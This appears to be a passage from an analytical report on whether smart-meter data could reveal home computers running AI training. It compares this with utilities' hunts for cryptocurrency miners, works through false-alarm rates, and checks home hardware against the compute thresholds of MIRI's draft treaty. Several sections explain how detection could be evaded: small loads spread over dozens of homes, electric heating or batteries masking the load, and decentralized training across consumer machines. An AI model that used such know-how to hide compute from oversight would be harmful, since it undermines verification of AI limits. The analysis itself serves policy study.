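In a hypothetical flat with gas heating and one occupant, the nightly minimum load averages 80 W with a standard deviation of 15 W. A computer drawing a constant 500 W raises the mean to 580 W. If successive nights have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two fortnightly means is about 9 W, so the rise is more than 50 standard errors. If the flat previously used 5 kWh a day, it now uses 17 kWh.

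The rise is equally large at 3 am, noon and 7 pm. It disappears after ten days, and the fall is as large as the rise. These features rule out a car charger, a timed pool pump and a heat pump, but not a dehumidifier, a heater on its lowest setting or borrowed medical equipment. The analyst can be almost certain that there is a new constant load of about 500 W, but has no good evidence that it is a computer.

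Thermostatic electric heating can hide a computer's load, because nearly all the electricity the computer uses becomes heat. Suppose a heater averages 800 W overnight in January. If a computer in the same room gives off 500 W of heat, the heater cuts back to about 300 W, and the flat's total consumption barely changes. The computer would show up in the meter data only in milder weather, when the room needed less than 500 W of heating. This limits detection where electric heating is common. CAR cites a Swedish survey in which electrically heated homes averaged nearly 2 kW even at night.

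### The same computer in a large house

Large houses with a heat pump and a car charger are still a small minority in Britain. Nesta, an innovation foundation, sorted 5,994 British homes into ten groups by their energy use between July 2023 and June 2024. One group, containing 3% of the homes, had peak use overnight, and over 60% of its households had an electric car. In another group, containing 2% of the homes, at least 30% had a heat pump and average use was 10,252 kWh a year.

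The car charges at 7 kW from midnight to 4 am, three nights a week. On those nights, the house's minimum load between those hours exceeds 7 kW. The analyst can avoid this problem by searching for the minimum from 10 pm to 7 am, which includes several half-hours without charging. This would not work if the car charged from an ordinary British socket, because it would need 12 hours at 2.3 kW to store the same 28 kWh. The analyst would then have to use the other four nights.

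The heat pump is a bigger problem. Suppose it draws 80 W more for every degree the night temperature falls below 15 °C, and night temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C. Temperature alone then gives the nightly minimum load a standard deviation of 320 W. If everything else contributes a standard deviation of 150 W, the combined figure is √(320² + 150²), or about 353 W.

A heat pump also reduces the computer's net effect on electricity use. If it delivers 3 units of heat for each unit of electricity, the computer's 500 W of heat saves it about 167 W, so the net rise in winter is about 333 W. If the second fortnight is 4 °C colder than the first, the heat pump alone adds 320 W, which looks nearly the same.

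The analyst can separate the two effects by fitting this equation to the nightly minimum B:

B = a + h × max(0, 15 − T) + c × A + e

T is the night's outdoor temperature in °C, and A is 0 before the date and 1 after it. The fit estimates a, the ordinary baseload, h, the heat pump's extra watts per degree, and c, the rise that temperature does not explain. What is left over is e. If the fit removes the whole temperature effect, the remaining spread is 150 W. With the same correlation between nights, the results for the two homes are:

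| Home and season | Rise | Standard error | Rise ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flat, gas heating | 500 W | 9 W | 54 |
| Large house, winter, no correction | 333 W | 220 W | 1.5 |
| Large house, winter, corrected for temperature | 333 W | 93 W | 3.6 |
| Large house, summer, spread of 60 W | 500 W | 37 W | 13 |

The uncorrected winter test would miss the computer. The corrected test barely detects it, and the correction would probably work less well with real heat pumps, which also defrost, heat water and follow timers. The computer would be obvious by summer, but a ten-day calculation in January would have ended months earlier.

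Ten such computers in the house would add several kilowatts and stand out in any season. They would also be easy to find if they were divided among ten small flats without electric heating.

### Solar panels and home batteries

Solar panels don't affect the night-time test, since they generate nothing then, but they do interfere with the comparison across the whole day. At noon the panels may power the computer directly, so the home draws nothing from the grid with or without the computer, and the only difference is that it exports 500 W less. *Monitoring Home Electrical Power Consumption Patterns Using Secondary Wireless Meters* (Shrestha and Trenbath, 2025), which covers 17 Colorado homes, found that solar panels lowered the median load by up to 0.5 kW, as much as the computer adds.

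An analyst with export readings can at least recognize these homes. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) treats a home as having panels if it exported more than 0.025 kWh, an average of 100 W, in each of at least ten 15-minute intervals over two and a half years. This rule would miss homes that use all their solar power themselves.

A battery can make the nightly minimum useless for detecting the computer. A home with a baseload of 185 W uses about 2.2 kWh over a 12-hour night, and the computer raises that to 8.2 kWh. A full 10 kWh battery can supply either amount, so the meter may read close to zero all night with or without the computer.

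The computer's extra energy use makes the battery take longer to recharge the next day, so the home imports more or exports less. An analyst should total imports minus exports over each 24 hours, which the computer raises by 12 kWh plus the battery's losses. Because sunshine varies, this daily figure might have a standard deviation of 6 kWh. If days are independent, the difference between two fortnightly means would then have a standard error of 2.3 kWh, and the computer's effect would still be about five standard errors. Changes in day length shift the figure too, so the analyst also needs an estimate of the panels' output.

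### Computers that were already there

The change test measures the increase in a computer's power, which may be less than its full load. Urban and Roth's *Energy Consumption of Consumer Electronics in U.S. Homes in 2024* estimates that the average American home desktop is active or idle for 6,090 hours a year, nearly 17 hours a day. It draws 51 W when active and 34 W when idle, so leaving one on all night hardly affects baseload.

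Running the gaming PC with an RTX 5080 at full load adds 377 W if the owner used to leave it idle, or 425 W if the owner used to switch it off. Either increase would be clear in the small flat. But if the owner was already playing for four hours every evening, the increase is much smaller at 8 pm than at 3 am or noon, because the computer was already drawing a lot of power in the evening. The added load then doesn't look constant across the day.

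The test is weaker if someone in the home already renders video overnight. Suppose the PC worked through three of the 14 earlier nights and idled through the others. The earlier mean is then 81 W higher, which cuts the rise to 296 W, and the spread of the earlier nights increases from 40 W to about 160 W. But if the nights are independent, the standard error is only about 44 W, so a change to working every night would still be visible.

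The test fails when the computer was already under heavy load throughout the earlier period. The baseload is high but doesn't rise if a researcher has trained models at home for years, or if someone has run the machine since moving in.

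## What utilities' searches for cryptocurrency miners have found

A cryptocurrency miner raises a home's readings by the same amount day and night, much as a computer training an AI model would. Utilities have had little reason to search homes for AI computing, but those in Iran, Russia and Malaysia have searched for miners for years.

### Why a miner is easier to find than other computers

Hajiaghapour-Moghimi, Heydari Tafreshi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Cryptocurrency Mining Loads' High Penetration Impact on Electric Power Grid*, take the Antminer S19 Pro as a typical mining machine. It draws 3.25 kW, or 78 kWh a day. Tehran's distribution company allows about as much for the combined peak of three or four ordinary homes. (The paper puts a home's contracted demand at 4.6 kW in one place and 6.4 kW in another, hence the range.)

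A miner earns money only while it runs. Households in Tehran pay about 0.6 US cents per kWh, so running one for a full day costs about 47 cents. Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues calculated that the S19 Pro would have stayed profitable throughout 2023 wherever power cost less than about 8 cents per kWh. This is probably why most of the evidence comes from countries with cheap electricity.

In the earlier example of a large house with a heat pump, a 500 W computer produced a winter rise of 3.6 standard errors, even after correcting for temperature. One S19 Pro miner would produce a rise of about 23 standard errors. Its owner also has a reason never to turn it off, while an AI calculation may end after ten days. So a method that finds miners might still miss the 500 W computer, and one that misses miners would almost certainly miss it.

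Power factor doesn't make miners easier to find. The mining machine that Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues measured had an average power factor of 0.99, almost the same as a heater's. Its third-harmonic current exceeded the permitted limit, but with a power factor that high, all its harmonics together cannot have exceeded about 14% of the current at the mains frequency. In the uncorrected power supply described earlier, the third harmonic alone was 73%.

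### How much electricity mining uses in Iran

Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues estimated the power that Bitcoin mining used in Iran in April 2024 by multiplying three figures:

- the power of the whole Bitcoin network, about 19.8 GW
- Iran's share of the network's calculations, about 4%
- the efficiency of the average mining machine worldwide divided by that of the average machine in Iran, or 33.85 / 9, because cheap electricity keeps old machines profitable

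They report 2.1 GW, but multiplying these rounded inputs gives about 3 GW. They also cite an unofficial figure of at least 2 GW for mining on Iran's distribution networks.

The paper gives 2.8% as mining's share of both Iran's total electricity consumption and the country's peak load. A load that runs day and night should make up a larger share of total consumption than of the peak, so the two figures can't both be exact. A rough figure of 2 or 3 GW for the mining load seems reasonable.

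None of these estimates separates homes from warehouses, farms and factories. The paper does distinguish large mining farms from "micro-miners", who run a few machines at home, and warns that network operators may not notice the micro-miners. It calculates that if 5% of Tehran's residential customers had mining machines, the average customer's contribution to the group's peak would rise by 27%. The 5% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have a good count of Iranian homes with mining machines.

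### Searching the meter data

Shakoor (2024), in *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection*, reviews the methods that utilities and researchers have tried or proposed. The main ones are:

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a customer's use with the same period last year | A year of readings | Misses machines that bypass the meter |
| Look for patterns in power, power factor and reactive power | A meter that records all three | Pumps and heaters look similar |
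| Sort customers into usual and unusual patterns of use | Interval readings | Miners can change their use to avoid it |
| Compare an area's supply with the sum of its meters | A smart meter for every customer | Finds only unmetered use |
| Measure harmonics | Extra instruments | Many other devices produce them |
| Trace internet traffic to mining services | Data from internet providers | Miners can disguise their connection |
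| Listen for fans or look for heat | Access to the area | Misses quiet, well-ventilated machines |

Shakoor thinks the first method works well on beginners, who typically plug one machine into their home supply. It works less well on a factory that shuts down an unprofitable production line and runs miners instead, because the factory's total use hardly changes.

According to Shakoor, the second method has a high rate of false alarms because water pumps and electric heaters produce readings like a miner's. Some miners exploit this similarity. *Illegal crypto mining disguised as farm heating* (2026), an article on a mining trade site, describes operators in Russia's Irkutsk region who pass their machines off as heating for greenhouses or poultry houses.

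### Two Iranian tests

The power company of Markazi province, south-west of Tehran, supplied the data for two studies that tried to identify miners from meter readings. Amiri and Askari (2022), in *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining*, began with a warning from Iranian utilities that many normal customers behave much like customers with miners. Their method, INBORN, has two steps:

1. Find combinations of meter attributes that recur often, and work out which of them separate miners from other customers. The attributes include the time, active and reactive power, voltage and power factor. One combination might be "between 3 and 4 am, above 3 kW, power factor above 0.95".
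2. Count how often each combination occurs for each customer, and train a decision tree on the counts. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether that combination occurs on more than 80% of nights.

An engineer can read the finished tree to see why it flagged a customer, as the utilities wanted. Amiri and Askari report that it is more accurate than the power company's existing systems. But a heater left on all night would also fit the combination in this example.

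The second study, *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri, 2025), used 15-minute readings from 58 customers, 41 with miners and 17 without. The readings covered active power, reactive power and power factor on each of three phases. Ordinary homes in Tehran have a single-phase supply, so at least some of these customers were probably not typical households.

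To these measurements the researchers added features from dynamic mode decomposition, a way of summarizing how readings change over time. If xₖ is the set of measurements at reading k, the method finds the matrix A that best satisfies:

xₖ₊₁ ≈ A xₖ

Each eigenvalue of A describes how one pattern in the data changes from one reading to the next. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 stays constant, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks by 10% at each reading. A daily cycle has a complex eigenvalue of size 1 and, with 96 readings a day, an angle of 360 / 96 = 3.75 degrees. Eigenvalues could help identify steady loads, but a pump that never stops would also have an eigenvalue of 1.

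Simorgh and colleagues then tried two kinds of classifier. Unsupervised methods sorted the customers into two groups without using the labels, while supervised methods learned from customers whose labels they had. The best accuracies were:

| | Meter measurements only | With the added features |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 62% | 74% |
| With labels | 79% | 85% |

Because 41 of the 58 customers had miners, a program that called every customer a miner would have scored 71%. The best unsupervised result was 74%, equivalent to 43 correct answers, or two more than that program would get. With 58 customers, the margin of error on 74% is about 11 percentage points either way. Without the added features, the unsupervised methods did worse than calling everyone a miner.

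The supervised result of 85% is more encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many customers the researchers held back for testing. If the test group was small, a few lucky guesses could account for the result.

In the unsupervised tests, the added features led the programs to label more customers as miners, which produced more correct identifications but also more false alarms. This raises accuracy in a sample where 71% of customers are miners, but would lower it on an ordinary street, where hardly anyone is. Simorgh and colleagues consider missing a miner worse than raising a false alarm, which makes sense for a utility short of electricity but less so for a household that is inspected unnecessarily.

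www1.ru (2025) reported that a smart meter from South Ural State University could identify people mining cryptocurrency on household contracts, and quoted an accuracy of 98% from a trial in nine Russian cities. That figure appears to describe how well the university's method forecasts ordinary consumption. The article doesn't give the number of miners the meter found or customers it wrongly flagged.

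### Electricity that bypasses the meter

Many of the miners that utilities catch are stealing electricity, by wiring their machines to a line or transformer ahead of the meter. The household readings then show nothing unusual. To find them, a utility can put a reference meter on the line that supplies an area and calculate:

unexplained loss = reference meter − sum of customers' meters − expected losses in the wires

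Suppose the reference meter records 62 kWh in an hour, 40 homes' meters add up to 48 kWh, and the wires should lose 3 kWh. The remaining 11 kWh is unexplained. That is an average of 11 kW, about what three mining machines draw.

Shakoor points out that this works only if every customer has a smart meter and all the meters' clocks are synchronized. If one meter's clock is 15 minutes fast, a 7 kW car charger that starts on the hour creates a false loss of 1.75 kWh in its first hour, because the meter counts only 45 minutes of charging before its own hour ends.

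The comparison shows which area has the loss, but not which customer is responsible. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024) narrows the search by relating the unexplained loss to each customer's recorded use. If someone has altered a meter to record half of what passes through it, the loss rises and falls with that customer's readings. A mining machine wired around the meter adds a constant loss that doesn't vary with anyone's readings. The paper also looks for customers with unusual patterns of use, but a customer who bypasses the meter for mining may still have the readings of an ordinary household.

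Feeder comparison can help detect stolen electricity, but it can't find a computer whose electricity is metered and paid for. Such a computer adds the same amount to the reference reading and to the sum of the customers' meters, so it doesn't affect the unexplained loss. The utilities' success in finding stolen power is therefore weak evidence that they could find AI computing in metered homes.

Several recent Russian cases involved theft of this kind:

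- In Makhachkala, the capital of Dagestan, losses of about 70% on an overloaded line turned out to come from a mining farm, according to ForkLog's *Illegal Mining Farm Overloads Power Grid in Makhachkala*, which relays the local network company.
- In May 2026, Rosseti Centre (2026), part of the state-controlled network group Rosseti, announced that it had found 42 machines in an abandoned building in the Bryansk region while inspecting sites with high losses. They had used almost 226,000 kWh, about ten weeks' running if each machine drew 3.25 kW.
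- In September 2026, a Novosibirsk court gave a two-year suspended sentence to a man who had taken 728,000 kWh from a transformer substation in a year. That is an average of 83 kW, enough for about 26 machines. Novosibirsk News's *Rosseti Novosibirsk secures suspended sentence for miner* (2026) adds that the region had found nine such farms the year before.
- In October 2026, police near Irkutsk closed the ninth illegal farm of the year, with 18 machines in soundproofed boxes in a forest, as reported in Kommersant's *Ninth illegal mining farm of the year closed in forest near Irkutsk* (2026).
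- On December 4, 2026, police in the Vladimir region announced the arrest of a man who had connected machines on his own land directly to a substation. They put the stolen electricity at more than 28 million roubles, according to Neshchimenko (2026), in *Organizer of illegal cryptocurrency mining detained in Vladimir region*.

### Miners on household meters

Russian utilities also look for miners who pay for their electricity but at the household rate, which is much cheaper than the business rate. Deputy energy minister Pavel Snikkars described the procedure to the newspaper Izvestia, according to ForkLog's *Russia Begins Identifying 'Home' Miners for Liability*. The utility looks for high consumption and changes in load, then sends an inspector to the home. If the inspector finds mining equipment, the utility bills the owner again at the business rate or goes to court.

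These cases are closer to the problem of finding AI computing, because the electricity usually passes through the meter. In August 2026, a court in Angarsk, near Irkutsk, ordered a businessman to pay about 3 million roubles over a mining farm whose electricity consumption he had passed off as household use, according to RAPSI's *Court recovers 3 million roubles from mining-farm owner* (2026).

The same month, police found 11 machines in a garage outside Moscow. The owner had altered the meter to under-record electricity use, but the reading was still high enough to prompt a check, according to Ishshuev (2026), in *Mining farm near Zelenograd found by abnormal electricity use*. Eleven typical machines would draw about 36 kW, so a meter that missed three-quarters of their use would still have recorded 9 kW around the clock.

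Irkutsk has the most cases. Its electricity supplier, Irkutskenergosbyt, had identified about 8,000 illegal mining farms by April 2026, according to *Illegal crypto mining disguised as farm heating*. At an earlier count, the supplier had filed 2,113 lawsuits over five years and won 1,348, according to ForkLog's *Irkutsk courts confirm 650 million rubles in damages from crypto mining*. Defendants had paid 104 claims before judgment, and more than 400 were still in court.

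Rosseti has begun using artificial intelligence to search for miners. Its head, Boris Ebzeev, told the Russian publication CNews that the company's software looks for unusual consumption and signs of meter tampering, according to DL News' *Engineers use AI to hunt Bitcoin miners*. He gave no figure for how often the software was right. He said the hardest cases were industrial sites, where inspectors have limited access, and machines in trailers or shipping containers, which operators can move at short notice.

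### Malaysia

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises that had used electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, and put its losses at more than $1 billion, according to *Malaysia cracks down on crypto power theft*. The average loss of about $72,000 per site would buy enough electricity, at an assumed 10 cents per kWh, to run about 25 typical mining machines for a year, so many of these operations were probably much larger than what would fit in a spare room.

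The utility says that it analyzes consumption patterns and is installing smart meters to help detect theft. *Power Thefts from Illegal Crypto Mining Jumped 300% in 6 Years* quotes the utility's figures for 2020 to 2024, which average 2,303 mining-related thefts a year and include a total of 1,699 complaints from the public. (The article gives this as 340 complaints a month, but it is 340 a year.) Even if each complaint had exposed a different theft, complaints would account for only about 15% of the thefts. The utility must have found most of the rest in other ways, but the published totals don't show how many it found from meter data.

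According to Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026), police in the southern state of Johor raided four rented premises on July 22 and 23, 2026, and arrested three people. The premises held 71 machines that had run around the clock for about a month. At 3.25 kW each, the machines would have drawn about 230 kW, or an average of nearly 58 kW per site.

### Cutting off the internet in two villages

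In an unusual test, a power company in Dagestan tried to separate mining from other loads. Alper's *Russian Power Engineers Develop New Solutions to Hunt Illegal Crypto Miners* relays the account from the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, which quoted Rosseti's North Caucasus branch. People in the villages of Balakhani and Maidanskoye had complained of frequent power cuts, and the company suspected miners. It arranged with internet and mobile providers to cut off the villages' internet access briefly while it measured the load.

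The load fell by 3.2 MW. The company calculated from this drop that about 900 mining machines had been running in the two villages, which had fewer than 900 families. That is about 3.6 kW per machine, which is plausible for a miner and its cooling.

The test works because miners, unlike heaters and pumps, need an internet connection to receive new work and submit results. Some other devices also turn off when the internet fails, but even if each of 900 families had switched off 300 W of televisions and computers, the load would have fallen by only 0.27 MW. Miners are therefore by far the most likely explanation for most of the drop.

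The evidence would be stronger if the company had also reported how much the load normally varied over such a period, whether it rose again when the connection returned, and what happened in a similar village that stayed online. Alper mentions none of these. The company also can't identify the houses involved from the area's total load. It would need interval readings from each home during the cut, and could then inspect the homes whose load fell by several kilowatts.

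The method would detect only some AI computing. A computer would become idle without a connection if it answered questions for remote users or had to exchange results with machines in other homes, but one training a model on files stored on its own disk could continue as normal. Cutting off everyone's internet to find a few computers would also be hard to justify in most places.

### What the records leave out

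Utilities and police announce the miners they find but rarely publish how many homes they inspected without finding one. That number is needed to judge how often their suspicions are wrong.

Irkutsk's network company is an exception (irk.today, 2024). In one week, its staff made 126 visits to check consumption data in areas where load was growing fastest, and found 17 cases of illegal electricity use. If each case came from a separate visit, staff found illegal use on about 13% of visits. But the company was looking for theft of all kinds, so the share of visits that uncovered a miner may have been much lower.

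The Irkutsk lawsuits offer another indirect clue about false alarms. Excluding cases that were won, paid early or still in court leaves fewer than 261 of the 2,113, which the supplier may have lost or withdrawn. Those would be at most about 15% of the finished cases. This isn't a false-alarm rate for meter data, because inspections presumably ruled out many mistaken suspicions before anyone went to court.

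At least one mistaken suspicion reached court. Irkutskenergosbyt sued a resident whose house used far more electricity than neighbouring houses, which the company attributed to mining. On a repeat visit, inspectors got inside and found the house partly flooded. The owner said he was drying it with electric heaters. He won the case, according to a separate irk.today report (2024).

The published cases are also much larger than a single home computer. Among the 2026 cases above that give a number of machines, the smallest had 11, which would draw about 70 times as much power as the 500 W computer. Some cases provide no evidence about meter data. Caucasian Knot's *Dagestani power engineers thwarted an attempt to connect an illegal mining farm* (January 2026) reported that a raid had found 76 machines in an apartment building before anyone had connected them.

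The records also do not show how many miners the utilities missed. To estimate that, a utility would have to inspect a random sample of the homes it had not flagged, and none of the companies above appears to have published such a check.

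## False alarms, missed homes and what a positive result means

No utility appears to have published both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate of its searches, and the Iranian study of 58 customers was too small to estimate them, so the calculations below use assumed rates.

### A search of one million homes

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 homes has a sustained computing load. Among one million homes, 1,000 have one and 999,000 do not. A test with a sensitivity of 85% flags 850 of the 1,000, and its precision depends on the false-alarm rate:

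| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 850 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.25% | 850 | 2,498 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 850 | 999 | 46% |
| 0.01% | 850 | 100 | 89% |

The 0.25% is the rate that *EnThM* reports for its detection of electricity theft, a different problem.

If p is the share of homes with the load, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

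For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate f has to fall to about p × s, the share of homes with the load times the share of those homes the test detects, which is 0.085% here. The rarer the load, the lower the false-alarm rate has to be. If only 1 in 10,000 homes had the load, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give 85 true flags and 1,000 false ones per million homes, a precision of 8%.

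People who look for intruders on computer networks have the same problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection works only with a low false-alarm rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his argument and argues that researchers still have no clear idea how low the rate must be. Even researchers who know about the problem can overlook it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they only later traced them to the base rate.

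For half-hourly readings alone, a false-positive rate of 1% looks more realistic than 0.1%. Under ideal conditions, random variation pushes a home past the three-standard-error threshold about once in 740 comparisons, which would produce 1,350 false flags among 999,000 homes. New loads that aren't computers would add to these. If 1% of households started running a dehumidifier, a heater or an oxygen concentrator around the clock during the period, the test would correctly detect a new constant load in nearly 10,000 homes but wrongly flag them as computing. Collecting more nights of data would reduce the errors caused by random variation but not those caused by other appliances.

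At a 1% rate, a utility would have 10,840 homes to visit. The Irkutsk network company's staff, who made 126 visits in one week, would need about 86 weeks at that pace. *EnThM* also warns that frequent false alarms make operators less attentive to alerts and reduce their trust in the system.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the analyst checks every flagged home against separate information, such as reactive power or a questionnaire. This second check passes 80% of the real computing loads and 5% of everything else. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, the results are:

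| First test's false-alarm rate | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 680 | 500 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 680 | 50 | 93% |

The improvement is large, but the search now misses 320 of the 1,000 homes, up from 150.

A second check on the same readings would remove far fewer false flags. A dehumidifier that never switches off looks like a computer at every hour of the day, so it would pass both checks. If 60% of the 9,990 false flags come from loads like this, 5,994 of them pass the second check, along with 5% of the rest. That leaves about 6,200 false flags and a precision of 10%. If the two checks were independent, precision would be 58%.

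*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyzes a more general version, in which a system flags people who match at least m suspicious attributes. As m rises, false positives fall very quickly. True positives hold steady at first and then fall too, so precision may stop improving much while the system misses more of its targets. The model assumes that the number of attributes an innocent person matches follows a Poisson distribution, which suits attributes that match independently. Statistics from the same household's meter don't match independently, so false alarms would fall more slowly than in the model.

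### Homes that the search misses

The 85% detection rate applies only to homes whose readings the utility has. In Great Britain, suppliers can read about 71% of home electricity meters remotely. Out of every 1,000 homes with sustained computing, a national search would cover about 710 and flag about 604, if these homes were as likely as others to have a remotely readable meter.

Screening would find far fewer homes if each load were small. The 1,000 homes in the example each add 500 W, or 500 kW in total. If the same total were spread over 16,000 homes, each would add about 31 W. In the earlier single-home test, with a correlation of 0.5 between successive nights, a rise had to reach 75 W to count, so that test would flag only about 4% of the 16,000. Lowering the threshold to 30 W would catch about half of them, but chance alone would then flag more than 110,000 other homes. Homes with a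 new appliance that adds about 31 W, such as an aquarium heater, could also be flagged.

Adding up all one million meters doesn't solve this, because the extra 500 kW averages only half a watt per home, and a slightly colder night changes the total by much more.

The single-home test also misses new computing on a machine that was already under heavy load. All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to avoid detection, and detection would be less reliable if someone were.

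### How much AI computation a kilowatt-hour buys

AI developers measure a computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 is a convenient card for converting watts into FLOP. It is from the current generation, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape*, from December 1, 2026, relays rumours that the next one won't arrive before 2028. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists a power of 575 W and a top speed of 419 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Assuming that training achieves half of that speed, one card performs:

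0.5 × 419 × 10¹² × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion operations a second, eight times as many. That figure is for calculations that use 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros, so it would greatly overstate the speed of most training.

The whole computer would draw about 630 W, or 15 kWh a day, according to a rough formula based on Rahman and Tajdari's measurements of a slightly smaller card. One kilowatt-hour then supports about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a rise of 100 W in a home's baseload could represent about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day. This is close to an upper limit for home equipment. An older card does less computing with the same electricity, and a heater does none.

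### Limits in a proposed AI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. No government has adopted it, but its numbers are specific enough to compare with a meter reading:

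- Training above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10²³.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips would have to move to a monitored facility. The H100 is an NVIDIA data-centre chip.

Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s would take to reach the two main thresholds, also at half speed with 8-bit numbers. The RTX 5090 rows below use the same assumptions:

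| Hardware | FLOP a day | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 years | 151 years |
| 16 H100s | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 RTX 5090s, with no losses from working together | 1.8 × 10²² | 13 hours | 55 days |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the thresholds should exclude most household and personal use. For a single gaming PC they clearly do.

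At 700 W each, 16 H100s draw 11.2 kW, or 269 kWh a day. The ordinary house in the earlier example used 3,425 kWh a year, or 9.4 kWh a day. Even the British group with many heat pumps averaged only 28 kWh a day. If the other parts of the servers took the same share of power as in NVIDIA's B300 server, the total would be about 18 kW, more than a typical European home's connection can supply. So if someone ran a cluster of this size at home and paid for the electricity, the utility could find it from a monthly bill.

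Smart-meter data could be useful to inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and they list power monitoring as one way to locate chips.

The draft also counts chips as one cluster, wherever they are, if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so a cluster can be spread over many homes. The limit is about 76 RTX 5090s by computing capacity but only 40 by memory, because 16 H100s have 1,280 GB and each RTX 5090 has 32 GB. Forty-one homes with one card each would therefore exceed the limit if they trained a model together, although none would use more electricity than a household that runs a dehumidifier and often uses a gaming PC.

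Finding 41 such homes among a million is much harder than finding 1,000. With a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test would flag 35 of them along with about 1,000 other homes, so its precision would be about 3%.

### Whether home machines can train large models

Until recently, the obvious reply was that home internet connections are too slow. In ordinary training across many machines, each works on its own examples, then all exchange their proposed changes to the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second. At that speed, each exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) would take about 8 days, and the 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

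Researchers have since found ways for machines to exchange much less data. Machines can take up to 500 steps on their own between exchanges with little loss of quality. They can also round the numbers they send, or send only some of them. But quality drops as more machines join. Going from one machine to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a data centre for the same result.

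The best test with consumer hardware is from 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how their company, Pluralis Research, trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days in May and June, with 330 outside machines taking part. It worked like this:

1. The system divides the model into seven consecutive stages, and each machine holds only one.
2. A batch of text passes through one machine at each stage and then back again, so that each machine can work out how to change its part. Compression cuts the data sent between stages about a hundredfold.
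3. Several machines hold copies of the same stage. Every 20 steps they average 5% of their parameters in the background, while training continues.

The run used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, three times the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring and about a thirtieth of the amount it prohibits. Per unit of computing capacity, the run processed 63% as much text as a comparable H100 cluster. The pooled machines had the capacity of about 40 H100s, so under the draft they would have been an illegal cluster unless someone moved them to a monitored facility.

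It is less clear how many of these machines were in homes. Of the machines, 55% had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, and the rest had workstation or data-centre cards. Pluralis required at least 80 GB of main memory, and the median machine had 504 GB, far more than a gaming PC usually has. Many were probably rented servers. At most about 60 outside machines took part at once, alongside 44 of Pluralis's own, which ran the first and last stages and did the averaging.

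Outside machines joined 669 times and stayed about three days on average, calculated from their total connected time, so a utility would often have had only three nights of readings to go on. These machines worked in the middle stages, where the cards were busy less than half the time and probably drew well below their rated power. Avraham and colleagues don't report the cards' actual power draw.

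Those middle stages achieved about 20% of the cards' rated 16-bit speed. At that rate, an RTX 5090 would do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, a fifth of the figure in the table above. The 1,000 homes in the base-rate example would need about nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The 150 homes that the test misses could still reach 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. A search that finds 85% of the homes could therefore do a lot to prevent the larger runs but very little to prevent the smaller ones. These estimates assume the method works with far more outside machines than the 60 in Pluralis's run, which nobody has shown.

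Larger internet-based runs have used larger machines. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the biggest collaborative run up to March 2026, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). That took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the prohibited amount, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. But each participant had eight B200 data-centre chips, which need about as much power as the 14.5 kW server described earlier. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), an October review, still lists slow and unreliable networks, mismatched hardware and firewalls as obstacles, even for institutions that want to pool their cards.

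Home machines may be better suited to a later stage of training, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the best. Machines can produce these attempts with little communication between them. Epoch AI describes a training run called INTELLECT-2 that used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a model with 32 billion parameters.

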